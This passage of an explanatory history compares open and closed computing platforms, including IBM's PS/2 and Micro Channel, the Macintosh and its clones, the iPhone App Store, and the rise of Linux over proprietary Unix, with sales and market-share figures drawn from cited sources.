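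The weak point of Compaq's machine was the bus, the set of shared connections through which add-in cards exchange data with the processor and memory. The PC/AT's bus carried only 16 bits at a time, so the new processor had to slow down whenever it dealt with a card. In April 1987, IBM launched a new range of computers, the Personal System/2, or PS/2. The more expensive models replaced the old bus with a faster one called Micro Channel, which did not accept the cards customers already owned.

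IBM had technical reasons to design a new bus. Owners of older machines often had to set small switches on each card by hand to stop it clashing with the others, and Bradley wrote that one purpose of the new bus, Micro Channel, was to do this automatically. But IBM had also patented Micro Channel, and firms needed a licence even to make cards for it. The Digital Antiquarian's *IBM's New Flavor* treats the technical explanations as a cover for a plan to regain control of the market.

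IBM wanted up to 5 per cent of sales for the PS/2 patents. In the spring of 1988 it also required clone makers to pay between 1 and 5 per cent of their past sales of older models before it would license the new patents to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Will Pursue Back Fees for ‘Clones’ of PCs* (1988). Many makers in Korea and Taiwan worked on very thin margins, so this charge could take most of their profit. One patent that IBM relied on, from 1974, covered almost any computer with a circuit for moving data without the processor's help, according to Slater's *IBM's PC and AT patents* (1988).

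Bradley disputes the usual account of these fees. He told Thomsen that no company ever paid a higher fee for a Micro Channel machine than for one of the older design, and that IBM had explained this badly. He said IBM raised its patent fees at about the same time because many clone makers did no development work and had no patents of their own to trade. He also said he had never been in the room for such decisions. Even by his account, IBM was charging clone makers, and now did so for the old design as well as the new one.

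Some rivals decided to pay for licences. Lewis (1988), in *Introducing the First PS2 Clones*, noted that Dell and Tandy showed Micro Channel computers in April 1988, only weeks after saying that customers were not asking for them. Dell agreed to pay royalties on future machines and back payments on those it had already sold. Canion remembered that the PS/2 "was about to succeed" by then, because the other manufacturers were buying licences.

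Compaq instead designed a 32-bit bus that also accepted the old cards, and offered it to its competitors. Few card makers would have supported a bus that only Compaq used, so sharing it made commercial sense. On 13 September 1988 Compaq and eight other firms, including Hewlett-Packard, Tandy and Zenith, announced the Extended Industry Standard Architecture, or EISA. Its slots had contacts at two depths, so that old cards touched only the upper set and new cards touched both. According to Dataquest's report *PC Logic Chip Sets* (1989), the founders wanted to avoid paying IBM royalties. IBM replied that EISA imitated Micro Channel and so proved IBM right, Computerworld reported in 1989.

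### Why buyers kept the old design

Lewis put the extra price of a Micro Channel machine from Dell or Tandy at about 30 per cent, and found no cards for it yet that outperformed the old ones. Suppose a company can buy an ordinary clone for 3,000 and reuse cards that would cost 600 to replace. The Micro Channel machine costs 3,900, plus 600 for new cards, so it must be worth 1,500 more to the company to justify the purchase. The 600 for new cards is a switching cost that IBM had imposed on its own customers, who could avoid it by buying from somebody else.

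The figures reported by The Digital Antiquarian agree with this. Seventeen months after the April 1987 launch, 66 per cent of the business computers being sold still used the old bus, and 20 per cent used Micro Channel. Large companies were IBM's best customers for the new range, and United Airlines alone bought 40,000 machines for its reservations system. Compaq's group did not announce EISA until September 1988, and the first EISA computers appeared in 1989, so buyers had chosen the old bus before the group offered an alternative.

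EISA never became the usual bus in PCs, and a later design, PCI, replaced both it and Micro Channel. EISA's announcement probably mattered more than the product, because it assured buyers that the old design would have a successor that still took their cards. It also showed that enough manufacturers would act together without IBM, which some doubted at the time. The Christian Science Monitor's *IBM's `bus' arrives, but some buyers may wait for the next one* (1988) quoted one sceptic who asked how quickly companies that normally competed could produce a sound product.

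IBM also failed to regain control of the operating system. It planned to replace DOS with OS/2 and asked Microsoft to write much of it. Meanwhile, Microsoft was developing Windows, which ran on top of DOS and therefore on every clone. Jim Cannavino, who took over IBM's PC business in 1989, told PBS that the contracts had given Microsoft most of the control over OS/2. In early 1990 the two companies failed to agree on terms for Windows, and Microsoft launched it alone.

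### IBM's share of the market

The table combines several sources because none gives IBM's share for every year on the same basis. *Market Share for the PC* (Libes, 1983) printed an estimate by the research firm IDC. Creatures of Thought's *The IBM PC, Part 2* is an online history. The magazine feature *Personal Computing* used figures from the firm Future Computing, and the trade newsletter Tech Monitor reported Dataquest's. Tech Monitor's *PC Shipment Slowed in 1996 Say IDC and Dataquest Surveys* covers the last two years.

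| Year | IBM's share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 17.3% | Personal computers (Apple 26.6%, Tandy 23.3%) | IDC, in Libes |
| 1983 | 26% | Machines costing over $1,000 (Apple 21%) | Creatures of Thought |
| 1984 | 31% | American sales by value | Future Computing, in *Personal Computing* |
| 1986 | 26% (projected) | American sales by value | Future Computing, in *Personal Computing* |
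| 1989 | 17.9% | World sales | Dataquest, in Tech Monitor |
| 1992 | 13.1% | World sales | Dataquest, in Tech Monitor |
| 1993 | 13.6% | World sales | Dataquest, in Tech Monitor |
| 1995 | 7.9% | World sales | Dataquest, in Tech Monitor |
| 1996 | 8.6% | World sales | Dataquest, in Tech Monitor |

Compaq took first place in the world PC market in 1994. IBM also fell behind Apple that year but regained second place in 1995, according to Dataquest's *Worldwide PC Market Grew 24 Percent in 1995* (1996).

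The drop between 1986 and 1989 looks steeper than it was, because the earlier figures cover only the United States, where IBM was stronger. Estimates for a single year can also differ a great deal. Tech Monitor reported that a survey of about 650 American computer shops put IBM's share at 34.7 per cent in 1989, up from the year before, though the survey left out Tandy's large business. Tech Monitor also noted that Dataquest changed its estimate of the 1992 world market by about $11 billion within a few months. Errors like these are far too small to explain the fall in IBM's share from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s.

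IBM's share of the American market was projected to fall from 31 per cent in 1984 to 26 per cent in 1986. This was before the PS/2, so the attempt to close the platform did not start IBM's decline. IBM's sales would still have grown at first, from about $2.8 billion to about $3.8 billion, because the market was expected to grow from $9 billion to $14.5 billion.

### Where the profit went

Lowe told PBS that IBM could still sell a lot of computers in these years "but it was getting difficult to make money". A clone maker could order parts from a catalogue and assemble them, and according to the column on the PC's history, the only custom component it needed was a name badge. Dozens of firms did this, and their competition pushed the price of the machine down towards its cost. Compaq still prospered, with sales of over $1 billion in 1987, which Canion attributed to low overheads.

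But all of these firms needed an operating system, and nearly all of them bought one from Microsoft. A Dataquest analyst told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that clone makers had sold 14.4 million computers by the end of 1987. PBS gives the price of a DOS licence as up to $50 a machine, so Microsoft could have collected at most $720 million from those sales. The true figure was surely lower, but Microsoft had paid only $50,000 for the system. In 1991, when the software company Novell offered $80 million for Digital Research, Microsoft had just earned $140 million in one quarter.

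Intel was in a similar position with the processor, and its influence later spread to the rest of the machine. In 1996 it introduced a new standard layout for the main circuit board and the case, which the rest of the industry adopted. *The IBM PC* describes this as the first time since IBM abandoned the PC/AT that one company had the power to set such a standard. Between 1987 and 1996, no single company controlled the PC's design. By the end of that period the best machines had about a hundred times the processing power of IBM's 1984 PC/AT, though part of that gain came with the 80386, which Compaq was already selling in 1986.

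Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, overstated IBM's loss when he told PBS that it had made a $100 billion mistake by giving a third of its market value to Intel and another third to Microsoft "by accident". Microsoft and Intel were worth so much largely because dozens of other firms sold machines that used their products, and IBM could not have kept all of those sales for itself with a closed design. IBM's record loss of $8 billion in 1993 doesn't measure the mistake either, because it covers the whole company, including mainframes.

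### Would a closed IBM PC have sold as well?

The nearest comparison is Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the leading maker of smaller business computers, which began its own personal computer in the same month that Lowe's team made its proposal. DEC had a similar deadline of nine months, but its managers insisted on making almost everything themselves, including the floppy disks and the processor. The machine took almost three years to become widely available and cost $4,000. Creatures of Thought reports that DEC sold 13,000 of them in 1983. A cheaper DEC model used the same processor as the IBM PC and could run some MS-DOS programs, but not most of those written for the IBM PC. It sold 23,000 units. DEC spent a total of $900 million on its personal computers and got almost nothing back.

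DEC made other mistakes unrelated to being closed. It announced three competing machines at once, advertised them badly and expected software to appear by itself. It also lacked IBM's name, which mattered a great deal to nervous corporate buyers. Martin Alpert, who ran a small company in Cleveland, switched his whole business to IBM add-ons as soon as he heard the PC was coming. By his account, customers wanted a standard and trusted IBM to provide one. That suggests a closed IBM machine would still have found buyers in 1981 if it had arrived on time.

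The effect of closing the PC would have depended on how IBM did it. If IBM had insisted on its own parts, it would almost certainly have missed its deadline and its target price. If it had kept the interfaces secret, it would have lost Alpert and firms like his, and customers would have had less reason to choose the PC over an Apple II. But customers in 1981 would hardly have noticed if IBM had bought the same parts and published the same manual while also paying Microsoft for exclusive rights to DOS and charging high fees for its patents from the beginning.

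This last version might have sold nearly as well for a few years and earned IBM much more. An exclusive licence would not have protected it forever, because Paterson had shown with CP/M that one programmer with a manual could imitate an operating system in a few months. But it would have delayed the clones, which was worth a lot in a market growing this fast. Customers would have paid more and had fewer machines to choose from when IBM could not meet demand. By 1987, when IBM began charging seriously for its patents, its customers already owned machines and cards that other companies were happy to support.

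## What did Apple gain and lose by keeping the Macintosh closed?

Apple's first successful computer was as open to outsiders as IBM's. The Apple II, which went on sale in June 1977, had slots for add-in cards, and Apple published the details that other firms needed to make them. Hundreds of companies made products for Apple's computers, according to The Silicon Underground.

Openness did not make the Apple II the market leader. According to Low End Mac, a website for owners of older Macintoshes, only 600 of the 150,000 personal computers sold in 1977 were Apples, while Tandy, which had 3,000 Radio Shack shops, sold 100,000. Apple II sales peaked at a million in 1984, or 15.8 per cent of the market, while the Commodore 64, a much cheaper home computer, sold 2.5 million. These figures come from sales data that Jeremy Reimer (2012), a technology writer, republished in *Total Share*. The data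 include cheap home computers, which is probably why they put Apple's share below 10 per cent in 1982, while IDC estimated it at 26.6 per cent.

### Apple v. Franklin

Only Apple could sell the computer itself, and in May 1982 it sued Franklin Computer to keep it that way. Franklin, a New Jersey firm with about 75 employees, had sold fewer than 1,000 of its ACE 100, which ran Apple II programs and accepted Apple II equipment. Franklin admitted copying fourteen of Apple's operating-system programs. Apple programmer James Huston had embedded his name in one of them, and his name also appeared on Franklin's disk.

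Franklin argued that it could not have written its own versions of Apple's programs. Software for the Apple II jumped to particular addresses inside Apple's code, so a substitute needed the same entry points in the same places. A Franklin engineer decided after 30 to 40 hours of work on the question that rewriting the start-up program was not feasible, but he never tried. Writing for the appeals court in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation*, Sloviter (1983) held that compatibility was "a commercial and competitive objective" with no bearing on Apple's copyright. Copyright protected Apple's version if someone could write a different program that did the same job. The court overturned the trial court's refusal to halt Franklin's copying and sent the case back.

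The ruling did not bar clean-room copying. But Apple estimated that writing the fourteen programs had cost more than $740,000, so a firm that wrote its own would have lost most of the savings that made copying attractive.

### The sealed Macintosh

The idea behind the Macintosh left little room for add-in cards. Jef Raskin, an early Apple employee, imagined a computer as common in the home and as easy to use as a toaster, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Apple Business Documents*. Raskin left in 1981 after a conflict with Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs, who was by then running the project. The machine Apple launched in January 1984 was still much like an appliance. It had a built-in screen and no expansion slots, and Apple provided no way for owners to add to its 128 kilobytes of memory. Opening the case took an unusually long screwdriver. The display was black and white,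 although the Apple II had offered colour seven years earlier.

Anyone could write and sell a Macintosh program without Apple's permission, and Microsoft became one of the main suppliers. But outsiders could not sell cards to go inside the machine, compatible computers, or the operating system for use on other hardware.

Apple kept the Macintosh closed for technical and commercial reasons. Every early Macintosh had the same screen, mouse and built-in routines for drawing windows and menus, so programmers knew exactly what they were writing for, and programs worked much alike. Apple also made its money from hardware, and anyone who wanted the Macintosh's operating system had to buy Apple's computer.

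Apple presented the Macintosh as a liberation. *Business Week* had declared IBM the winner in personal computers in 1983, and Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, planned the Macintosh launch as a duel between the two companies, according to Mac History. Apple's advertisement during the January 1984 Super Bowl drew on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In it, a woman runs past rows of identical grey men and throws a hammer at a giant screen on which a Big Brother figure is lecturing them. Viewers took the figure to be IBM. Yet IBM PC owners could add other firms' expansion cards or switch to a compatible computer from Compaq, while Macintosh owners had neither option.

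### The Gates memo

On 25 June 1985 Bill Gates and his colleague Jeff Raikes sent Apple a memo urging it to license the Macintosh to other manufacturers. Cult of Mac's *In 1985, Bill Gates Pitched Apple To Make The Mac Into Windows* reprints it in full. They argued that no personal computer company, "not even IBM", could create a standard without independent support. When IBM's design had a fault, other firms fixed it. Hercules sold a card that gave sharper graphics, and Compaq made a portable version. Gates and Raikes estimated that the IBM design had more than 100 times the Macintosh's engineering resources behind it, not counting the firms that made cards.

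They recommended licensing three to five large manufacturers. Their first choices included AT&T, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard, which already had sales forces calling on big companies. They wrote that corporations thought it risky to be locked into the Macintosh because nobody else sold a compatible machine. Several other reasons they gave for its poor sales had little to do with licensing: Apple had been slow to offer a hard disk, a bigger screen and more memory, was getting bad publicity, and had too few salespeople for corporate customers.

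Gates had a commercial interest in his advice, since Microsoft sold programs for the Macintosh and would have gained customers from every compatible machine. According to Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history*, Sculley and Jean-Louis Gassée, who ran the Macintosh business, ignored the memo, and Microsoft released Windows 1.0 five months later. The Digital Antiquarian (2018) reports that Sculley's managers were openly suspicious of Microsoft after Jobs resigned in September 1985.

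Others at Apple later proposed licensing, but executives worried about hardware sales. Michael Spindler, then chief operating officer, told Sculley that it was "too late to license", according to Cult of Mac.

### Apple v. Microsoft

Apple tried to use copyright to stop Microsoft from imitating the Macintosh. In October 1985 it complained that Windows infringed its rights in the Macintosh's screen displays, and on 22 November the companies settled. Apple licensed Microsoft to use the disputed displays in "present and future software programs". In return, Microsoft promised an improved version of its word processor for the Macintosh and delayed the release of its Excel spreadsheet for IBM-compatible machines. Apple's first draft would have limited the licence to the existing version of Windows, but Microsoft refused, and Apple gave way at a time when it badly needed business software.

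Windows 1.0 placed its main windows side by side. Windows 2.0 let them overlap, as the Macintosh did, and Apple sued Microsoft on 17 March 1988 (Hsu, 1994, *A Comparison of the Apple vs. Hewlett-Packard/Microsoft and Lotus vs. Borland*). The first ruling, *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (Schwarzer, 1989), favoured Apple. It held that Microsoft's licence covered only the displays in Windows 1.0 and that overlapping windows were a fundamental change.

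The court then went through the similarities one by one. Apple wanted to argue that Microsoft had taken the overall "look and feel" of the Macintosh, even if copyright did not protect each part (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Rymer (1994), in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*, rejected that argument on appeal. The licence covered more than 90 per cent of the disputed features in Windows, and copyright did not protect the rest. Apple could not own the idea of a screen laid out like a desktop, which came from the research laboratory of Xerox, the copier company. So little protected material remained that only a virtually identical copy would have infringed.

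Apple would have had a better case without the 1985 agreement, though it could not have claimed windows, icons and menus as such. It could stop other firms from selling Macintoshes but not from making PCs that looked increasingly like them.

### The clone licences

No large manufacturer cloned the Macintosh without permission, as Compaq had cloned the IBM PC. A clean-room team would have had to reproduce 64 kilobytes of built-in software, compared with 8 for IBM's BIOS. PC cloners could also buy their operating system from Microsoft, but no outside company sold the rest of the Macintosh's. Apple did not permit clones until 1994.

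The first clones, in 1995, were faster than Apple's computers and cost less. Radius sold a 110-megahertz machine in March, when Apple's fastest ran at 100, and Power Computing, a Texas firm that sold directly to customers, released a 120-megahertz machine a month later. Other makers undercut Apple's entry-level models. These clones are the best evidence that keeping the platform closed had left Macintosh owners with slower, more expensive computers.

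The sales figures in the table come from Low End Mac's *The Macintosh Clone Era*. The market shares are also Low End Mac's, except those for 1996 and 1997, which come from Apple's annual report, *Form 10-K* (1997), and are for financial years ending in September.

| Year | Apple's Macintosh sales | Clone sales | Apple's share from the Macintosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.3 million | none | 5–6% |
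| 1991 | 2.1 million | none | 11.2% |
| 1992 | 2.5 million | none | 12% |
| 1995 | 4.5 million | first clones | 9% |
| 1996 | 4.0 million | about 275,000 | 5.7% |
| 1997 | 2.8 million | about 400,000 | 3.6% |
| 1998 | 2.7 million | last clones | 2.7% |
| 1999 | 3.8 million | none | 3.2% |

In February 1997 Apple bought NeXT, the company Jobs had founded after leaving Apple, and Jobs was soon Apple's effective leader. In September, Apple's executives made their case against the clones at a press conference, summarised in *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (Tidwell, 1997). They said Apple would earn a gross profit of about $750 on a $3,000 computer but collected only about $50 for each clone, and that 99 per cent of clone sales went to existing Macintosh owners.

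On those figures, Apple lost $700 when a clone replaced one of its own sales and gained $50 when a clone went to a new customer. To break even, it needed at least fourteen of every fifteen clones to go to new customers. Microsoft did not face this problem because it had no computers to sell. The executives suggested that Apple had set the fee so low because Windows was already dominant and a higher fee would not have attracted licensees.

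Apple gave the 99 per cent figure while defending an unpopular decision, and without the clones some of those existing customers would have bought a PC or kept their old machine. The clones also cannot explain most of the fall in Apple's sales. In 1997 Apple sold 1.2 million fewer Macintoshes than the year before, while clone makers sold only about 125,000 more.

The damage to profits was more serious. If all 400,000 clones sold in 1997 had replaced Apple machines, they would have cost Apple about $280 million in profit. Apple reported a loss of $1,045 million that year, including $667 million in special charges, mainly for buying NeXT and for restructuring. The clones could account for up to three-quarters of the remaining $378 million, or all of it if the Los Angeles Times' *Apple Signals Probable End of Mac Clones* was right that they had about 21 per cent of the Macintosh market. Jobs,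 who reportedly called the clone makers "leeches", therefore had a good argument about profit but a weak one about sales.

Apple (1997) announced on 2 September that it would buy Power Computing's Macintosh business for $100 million in shares. Power Computing had rights to the older operating system until about 2002, so Apple could not wait for its licence to run out. Apple declined to extend the other makers' licences and, with one late exception, did not give them its new operating system. An analyst at Dataquest told the Los Angeles Times that the decision would help Apple return to profit but could not be good for the Macintosh market as a whole.

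Sales rose 40 per cent in 1999. Low End Mac partly credits the end of the clones, but Apple had also launched the iMac, a popular new home computer, in 1998 and cut its confusing range to a handful of models. Apple still allowed no clones in 2012, when it was selling 18 million Macintoshes a year, four times as many as in 1995.

Microsoft had helped keep the platform alive. In August 1997 it bought $150 million of non-voting Apple shares and promised to make Office for the Macintosh for five years, while Apple made Microsoft's web browser the default. Battelle Media's *The Rhymes of Tech History* calls this a rescue, though the promise of Office was probably worth more than the money. Apple had $1.46 billion in cash and short-term investments that September, and it told investors that customers often chose between a Macintosh and a Windows PC based on the software available.

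### Why the Macintosh lost ground

The dates only partly support the view of many industry experts, reported by the Los Angeles Times in 1997, that Apple declined because it refused to license the Macintosh in the 1980s. Campbell-Kelly (2014), in *The Shaping of the Personal Computer*, warns that much journalism about the personal computer is bad history. PC-compatible machines passed half of the market in 1986, four years before Windows 3.0, the first widely successful version of Windows. Most buyers had therefore chosen the IBM design while it still required typed commands. If Apple had started licensing in 1985, it would have had to win over manufacturers and customers very quickly.

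Price clearly mattered. Apple brought out cheaper models in late 1990, and its sales rose by about 60 per cent the next year. Its market share roughly doubled, helped by a fall in PC sales. Yet a low price did not save other machines that could not run IBM's software. Commodore's Amiga, launched in 1985, cost less than a Macintosh, had colour and could take far more memory, but Commodore went bankrupt in 1994. Atari's cheap rival had left the market the year before. Price seems to have affected the size of Apple's minority share more than it affected whether Apple stayed in the minority.

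Apple was also late with important products. It did not sell a colour Macintosh until 1987, and by 1995 Windows had matched much of what had made the Macintosh distinctive. Apple's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, fell from 26 per cent in 1995 to 10 per cent in 1996, then recovered to 19 per cent in 1997. Most of the 1996 fall came from a $616 million charge for unsold stock and cancelled orders, after Apple misjudged demand. Another $145 million went on quality problems. Without those charges the margin would still have been about 18 per cent, because Apple had cut its prices to compete.

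Apple's weakness in large companies is harder to separate from its refusal to license the Macintosh. Digital Equipment or Hewlett-Packard could have sold Macintoshes to businesses that Apple's small sales force never reached, and a second supplier would have reassured buyers afraid of lock-in. Licensing early would probably have made the platform larger, but it is much less certain that it would have made Apple richer. Competition among clone makers had left IBM with little profit on its PCs. Apple, unlike IBM, would still have owned the operating system, but it would have had to rely on licence fees like Microsoft's while its hardware profits shrank. In 1995, with about 9 per cent of the market and almost no clones, Apple made a profit of $424 million.

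### The iPhone

When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, it did not let outsiders write programs that ran directly on the phone, and offered them only web pages. It changed this in July 2008 by opening the App Store. Anyone who pays Apple a yearly fee can submit an app, but Apple reviews each one and for years allowed no other shop on the phone. It generally took 30 per cent of the price of paid apps and of digital goods sold inside them, and later cut the rate to 15 per cent for small developers. A developer who charged $10 kept $7, and one who gave an app away owed no commission. (Courts and regulators have since made Apple relax some of these rules.)

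The App Store gives Apple more control over software than it ever had on the Macintosh, whose developers needed no approval and paid no commission. Developers still came because iPhone owners were numerous and willing to spend. Macintosh clones had cost Apple sales of its own computers, but outside apps make a phone more valuable without replacing its sale. Apple could therefore admit as many developers as it liked and still refuse every other manufacturer.

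The research firm Counterpoint estimated that Apple had about 18 per cent of world smartphone shipments in 2022 and about 85 per cent of the industry's operating profit. By those figures, Apple's operating profit per phone was roughly 25 times its rivals' average. Most of the other phones ran Google's Android, which many manufacturers can use, and competition among those manufacturers kept their profits low, much as it had for the makers of PC clones.

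Android phones outsell iPhones by more than four to one, which supports the view that open platforms win more users, but not that they earn their owners more profit or that closed platforms cannot survive. The iPhone also had advantages that the Macintosh lacked. In 2007 no rival had a standard as entrenched as the IBM PC's, and people mostly chose their own phones, so Apple did not have to persuade corporate buyers who wanted a second supplier. Apps were cheap to replace, and many services worked on any phone through the web, so being in the minority was much less of a disadvantage for an iPhone owner than for someone with a Macintosh in an office full of PCs.

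## How did Linux displace proprietary Unix, and who profited?

The iPhone's operating system and Android both go back to Unix, which Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1969. Apple's system contains code from a version of Unix, and Google built Android on Linux, which imitates Unix without using its code. AT&T owned Unix, and computer makers sold their own versions of it on expensive machines through the 1980s and 1990s. Advocates of open AI models cite Linux's defeat of these proprietary versions more often than any other precedent. Mark Zuckerberg did so in 2024 when he explained why Meta published its models.

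### How universities got Unix

The usual explanation for AT&T's cheap Unix licences is the consent decree it accepted in 1956, the same week as IBM's. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues in *Unix and Adversarial Interoperability* (2020) that the decree left AT&T unable to do much with Unix. Cole, who used Unix as a student in the 1970s, writes in *UNIX* (2018) that the law required AT&T to license it to anyone who asked.

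Two AT&T employees contradicted this. Wilson (1985), who managed AT&T's software sales, wrote in *The Business Evolution of the Unix System* that the decree did not cover software, so AT&T was neither required to license Unix nor barred from the software business. He recalled that nobody there wanted to ask the Justice Department for a ruling, so the company followed the decree's licensing procedures and made clear that it did not intend to sell software commercially. Ritchie (1985), in *AT&T and Unix*, also denied that AT&T "had to" license universities, and said that it did so to support education and to raise the profile of Bell Labs among scientists. Both men had reason to make their employer look generous, but Wilson's account also explains why AT&T was halfhearted about licensing. The decree probably did more to stop AT&T from selling Unix as a product than to make the company share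 the code.

A Dutch university paid a $150 administrative fee and no royalty for its 1974 Unix licence, according to Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices*. It could use Unix only for teaching and research, and could show it only to its own staff and students. Other customers paid $20,000, according to a 1975 document quoted on TUHS, a Unix history mailing list. A suitable computer cost between $50,000 and $150,000, so the software was a small part of a university's bill.

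AT&T supplied the source code but no help, so users had to solve problems together. Wilson remembered its policy as "As is, no support, payment in advance!" Cole describes universities sending each other photocopies of the signature page of their AT&T licences and then exchanging code freely. Their access was open within limits, and AT&T still controlled the system.

### Rival versions

AT&T began selling Unix as a product in January 1983, with training and support. In February 1984 it was charging universities $800 for the newest release, plus a fee for each additional computer, and $16,000 if they wanted to use it for administration. Sun, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Digital Equipment and many others sold their own versions under licence. Some of these versions were based on AT&T's System V and others on BSD, a version developed at the University of California, Berkeley, that had networking before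 AT&T's did.

The versions of Unix looked alike, but a program compiled for a Sun computer would not run on one from Hewlett-Packard, and developers often had to change its source code as well as recompile it. Suppose adapting a program costs $50,000 per version, and each of six versions has 500 customers for it. The cost is $100 per customer, but with one common version and 3,000 customers it would be about $17. PC software had the advantage of a common version. Although Unix was supposed to be portable, its customers also faced a switching cost whenever their supplier raised prices or failed.

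AT&T's licensees soon learned how little control they had over Unix. In late 1987 AT&T announced that it had bought a large stake in Sun and would give Sun preferential treatment as it developed new versions of Unix. Other manufacturers feared that Sun would always get a head start, according to Salus (2015), *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars*. In May 1988 Digital, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and several European firms formed the Open Software Foundation to produce a Unix free of AT&T's licence. Its founding principles included "fair and stable licensing terms", according to TUHS's *Thoughts on UNIX Licensing vs UNIX Technology*. AT&T and Sun responded by forming Unix International. Each group signed up about 200 members, but neither produced a version that everyone used. In 1993 AT&T's Unix business passed to the software company Novell, and Unix International disbanded.

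### GNU and the licence that keeps code open

Two groups were meanwhile writing replacements for AT&T's code. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced GNU in September 1983. Stallman (1983), in *Initial Announcement*, wrote that he could not in good conscience sign a nondisclosure agreement or a software licence, so he would write a complete Unix-compatible system and give it away. (He later explained that he meant users should be free to share and change it, whatever they paid.)

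Stallman chose to imitate Unix partly because its interfaces were already fixed. A volunteer could rewrite one Unix program without consulting anybody, and the new version would probably work with the rest. Makers of disk drives for IBM's mainframes had also relied on fixed interfaces.

His General Public License, or GPL, first published in 1989, uses copyright to keep software open. Anyone may copy, alter and sell a GPL program, but anyone who distributes an altered version must supply its source code and give the recipients the same rights. If a company improves the program and sells copies, its customers can therefore pass the improvement to its competitors. A company that alters the program only for its own use does not have to publish its changes, and this exception became valuable to firms running large data centres.

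Berkeley's licence is much looser, and lets a company put the code in a closed product and keep its changes private. Kirk McKusick, who worked on BSD, recalls in his 1999 chapter for O'Reilly that makers of networking products could no longer afford AT&T's rising fees and asked for Berkeley's networking code on its own. Berkeley published it in June 1989, requiring little more than a credit. Volunteers then rewrote hundreds of Unix programs from their published descriptions. By June 1991 only six files of the kernel, the system's core, were missing, and a programmer wrote replacements for them within six months.

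A meeting in Palo Alto chose the label "open source" on 3 February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would publish its web browser's source code (Open Source Initiative, 2006). The participants wanted a more businesslike name than "free software". Open Path's *Something Big Happened in 1998* found a few earlier uses of the label but no wide circulation. Writers who credit open source with changes in the 1980s therefore mean the free software movement. The IBM PC was neither open source nor free software, because nobody else had the right to copy its BIOS.

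### Linux

GNU had most of an operating system by 1991 but no working kernel. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote one for PC clones with Intel's 386 processor. In his announcement, which the Linux Foundation has reprinted, he called it "just a hobby" and said that two GNU programs already ran on it. His original terms forbade distributing Linux for money. In the *Release Notes for Linux v0.12* (1992), he proposed moving it to the GPL from 1 February if contributors agreed. Under the GPL, companies could sell Linux, and Red Hat and others built businesses on doing so.

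Linux ran on PCs, which cost a small fraction of what Unix workstations did because Compaq and the other clone makers had been competing for years. It also followed Unix's conventions closely, so a company could often move its Unix programs to Linux with modest changes, and its staff already knew the commands. But cheap hardware and compatibility do not explain why Linux overtook BSD, which ran on the same PCs, cost nothing and had years of development behind it.

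Linux displaced proprietary Unix partly because of a lawsuit over BSD, Berkeley's version of Unix. In January 1992, the company BSDI started selling a Berkeley-based system for $995. It advertised the system as 99 per cent cheaper than System V with source code, which implies that AT&T's product cost roughly $100,000. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued. When the parties settled in January 1994, Berkeley had to remove only three of 18,000 files, but the uncertainty had slowed BSD's development for nearly two years. Salus thinks Linux gained support as a result.

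The licence probably mattered too, especially to large companies. IBM could improve Linux knowing that Sun could not sell a better version without revealing the changes. Nor could Torvalds do what AT&T had done in 1987 and favour one manufacturer. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write, so changing the licence would require the agreement of thousands of people and firms. (BSD's users did not have to worry about a change of licence either, but a rival could take their work without giving anything back.)

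Most Linux contributors are now paid. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers in the version of Linux that Torvalds released in February. Intel's employees contributed 11.1 per cent, the largest share of any company, followed by Google's with 7.7 per cent and Red Hat's with 5.8 per cent. Developers without an employer contributed 3.9 per cent, and Corbet could not identify the employers behind another 9.8 per cent. Volunteers therefore wrote at most about 14 per cent of the changes.

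### IBM's billion dollars

In December 2000 IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, announced that the company would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, including hardware and software development, a new Linux Technology Center and marketing. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, an IBM vice-president, told Richtmyer (2000), in *IBM to spend $1B on Linux*, that most of this overlapped with IBM's other investments. *IBM's Pragmatic Embrace of Open Source* (Samuelson, 2006) put IBM's spending on developing Linux and other open-source projects at $100 million a year. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that only a modest part of the billion paid for code that everyone could use.

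Gerstner said that IBM's rivals Sun, Microsoft and the storage company EMC were "running the last big proprietary play" the industry would see for a long time (Wilcox, 2000, *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*). Wladawsky-Berger warned that customers who committed to one vendor's system were stuck when something happened to that vendor. IBM had itself locked in customers, and it had its own version of Unix, called AIX.

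In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on Joel on Software, Joel Spolsky, who ran a small software company, explained that IBM was becoming a consulting company and wanted business software to be cheap because customers bought it alongside IBM's services. Microsoft had wanted cheap PCs for the same reason.

But Dell's computers could run Linux too, so competition would soon pass the saving on to customers unless IBM also sold something Dell could not match. Spolsky saw this danger at Sun, which supported free software while promoting Java, a programming system that let the same program run on any maker's computer. Sun made its money from hardware, yet it was making both software and hardware easier to replace.

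IBM had more sources of income, since it sold mainframes, consulting and its own closed software to run on Linux. Samuelson reports that proprietary software still brought in about a quarter of IBM's revenue in 2006, and a much larger share of its profits. She estimated that companies together were investing over $1 billion a year in Linux, so IBM was paying at most a tenth of the cost of a system it could use in full. One early customer, the Scandinavian telephone company Telia, replaced 70 Sun servers with a single IBM mainframe. Telia now depended on IBM's hardware instead of Sun's, but programs written for Linux would be easier to move to another supplier's machines.

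IBM did less well with ordinary servers, where Linux ran equally well on every manufacturer's machines, and it sold that business to Lenovo in 2014. In 2013, IBM had committed a second billion dollars to Linux, this time on its own Power processors, as Linux Magazine's *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux* reported. The director of IBM's Linux centre had earlier told Computerworld's *Will IBM Linux budget partially eclipse Sun* that IBM had no interest in owning a distribution, a packaged version of Linux. But in 2019 IBM bought Red Hat, the leading seller of a Linux distribution, for $34 billion. Oracle had already acquired Sun by then.

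### How far Linux spread

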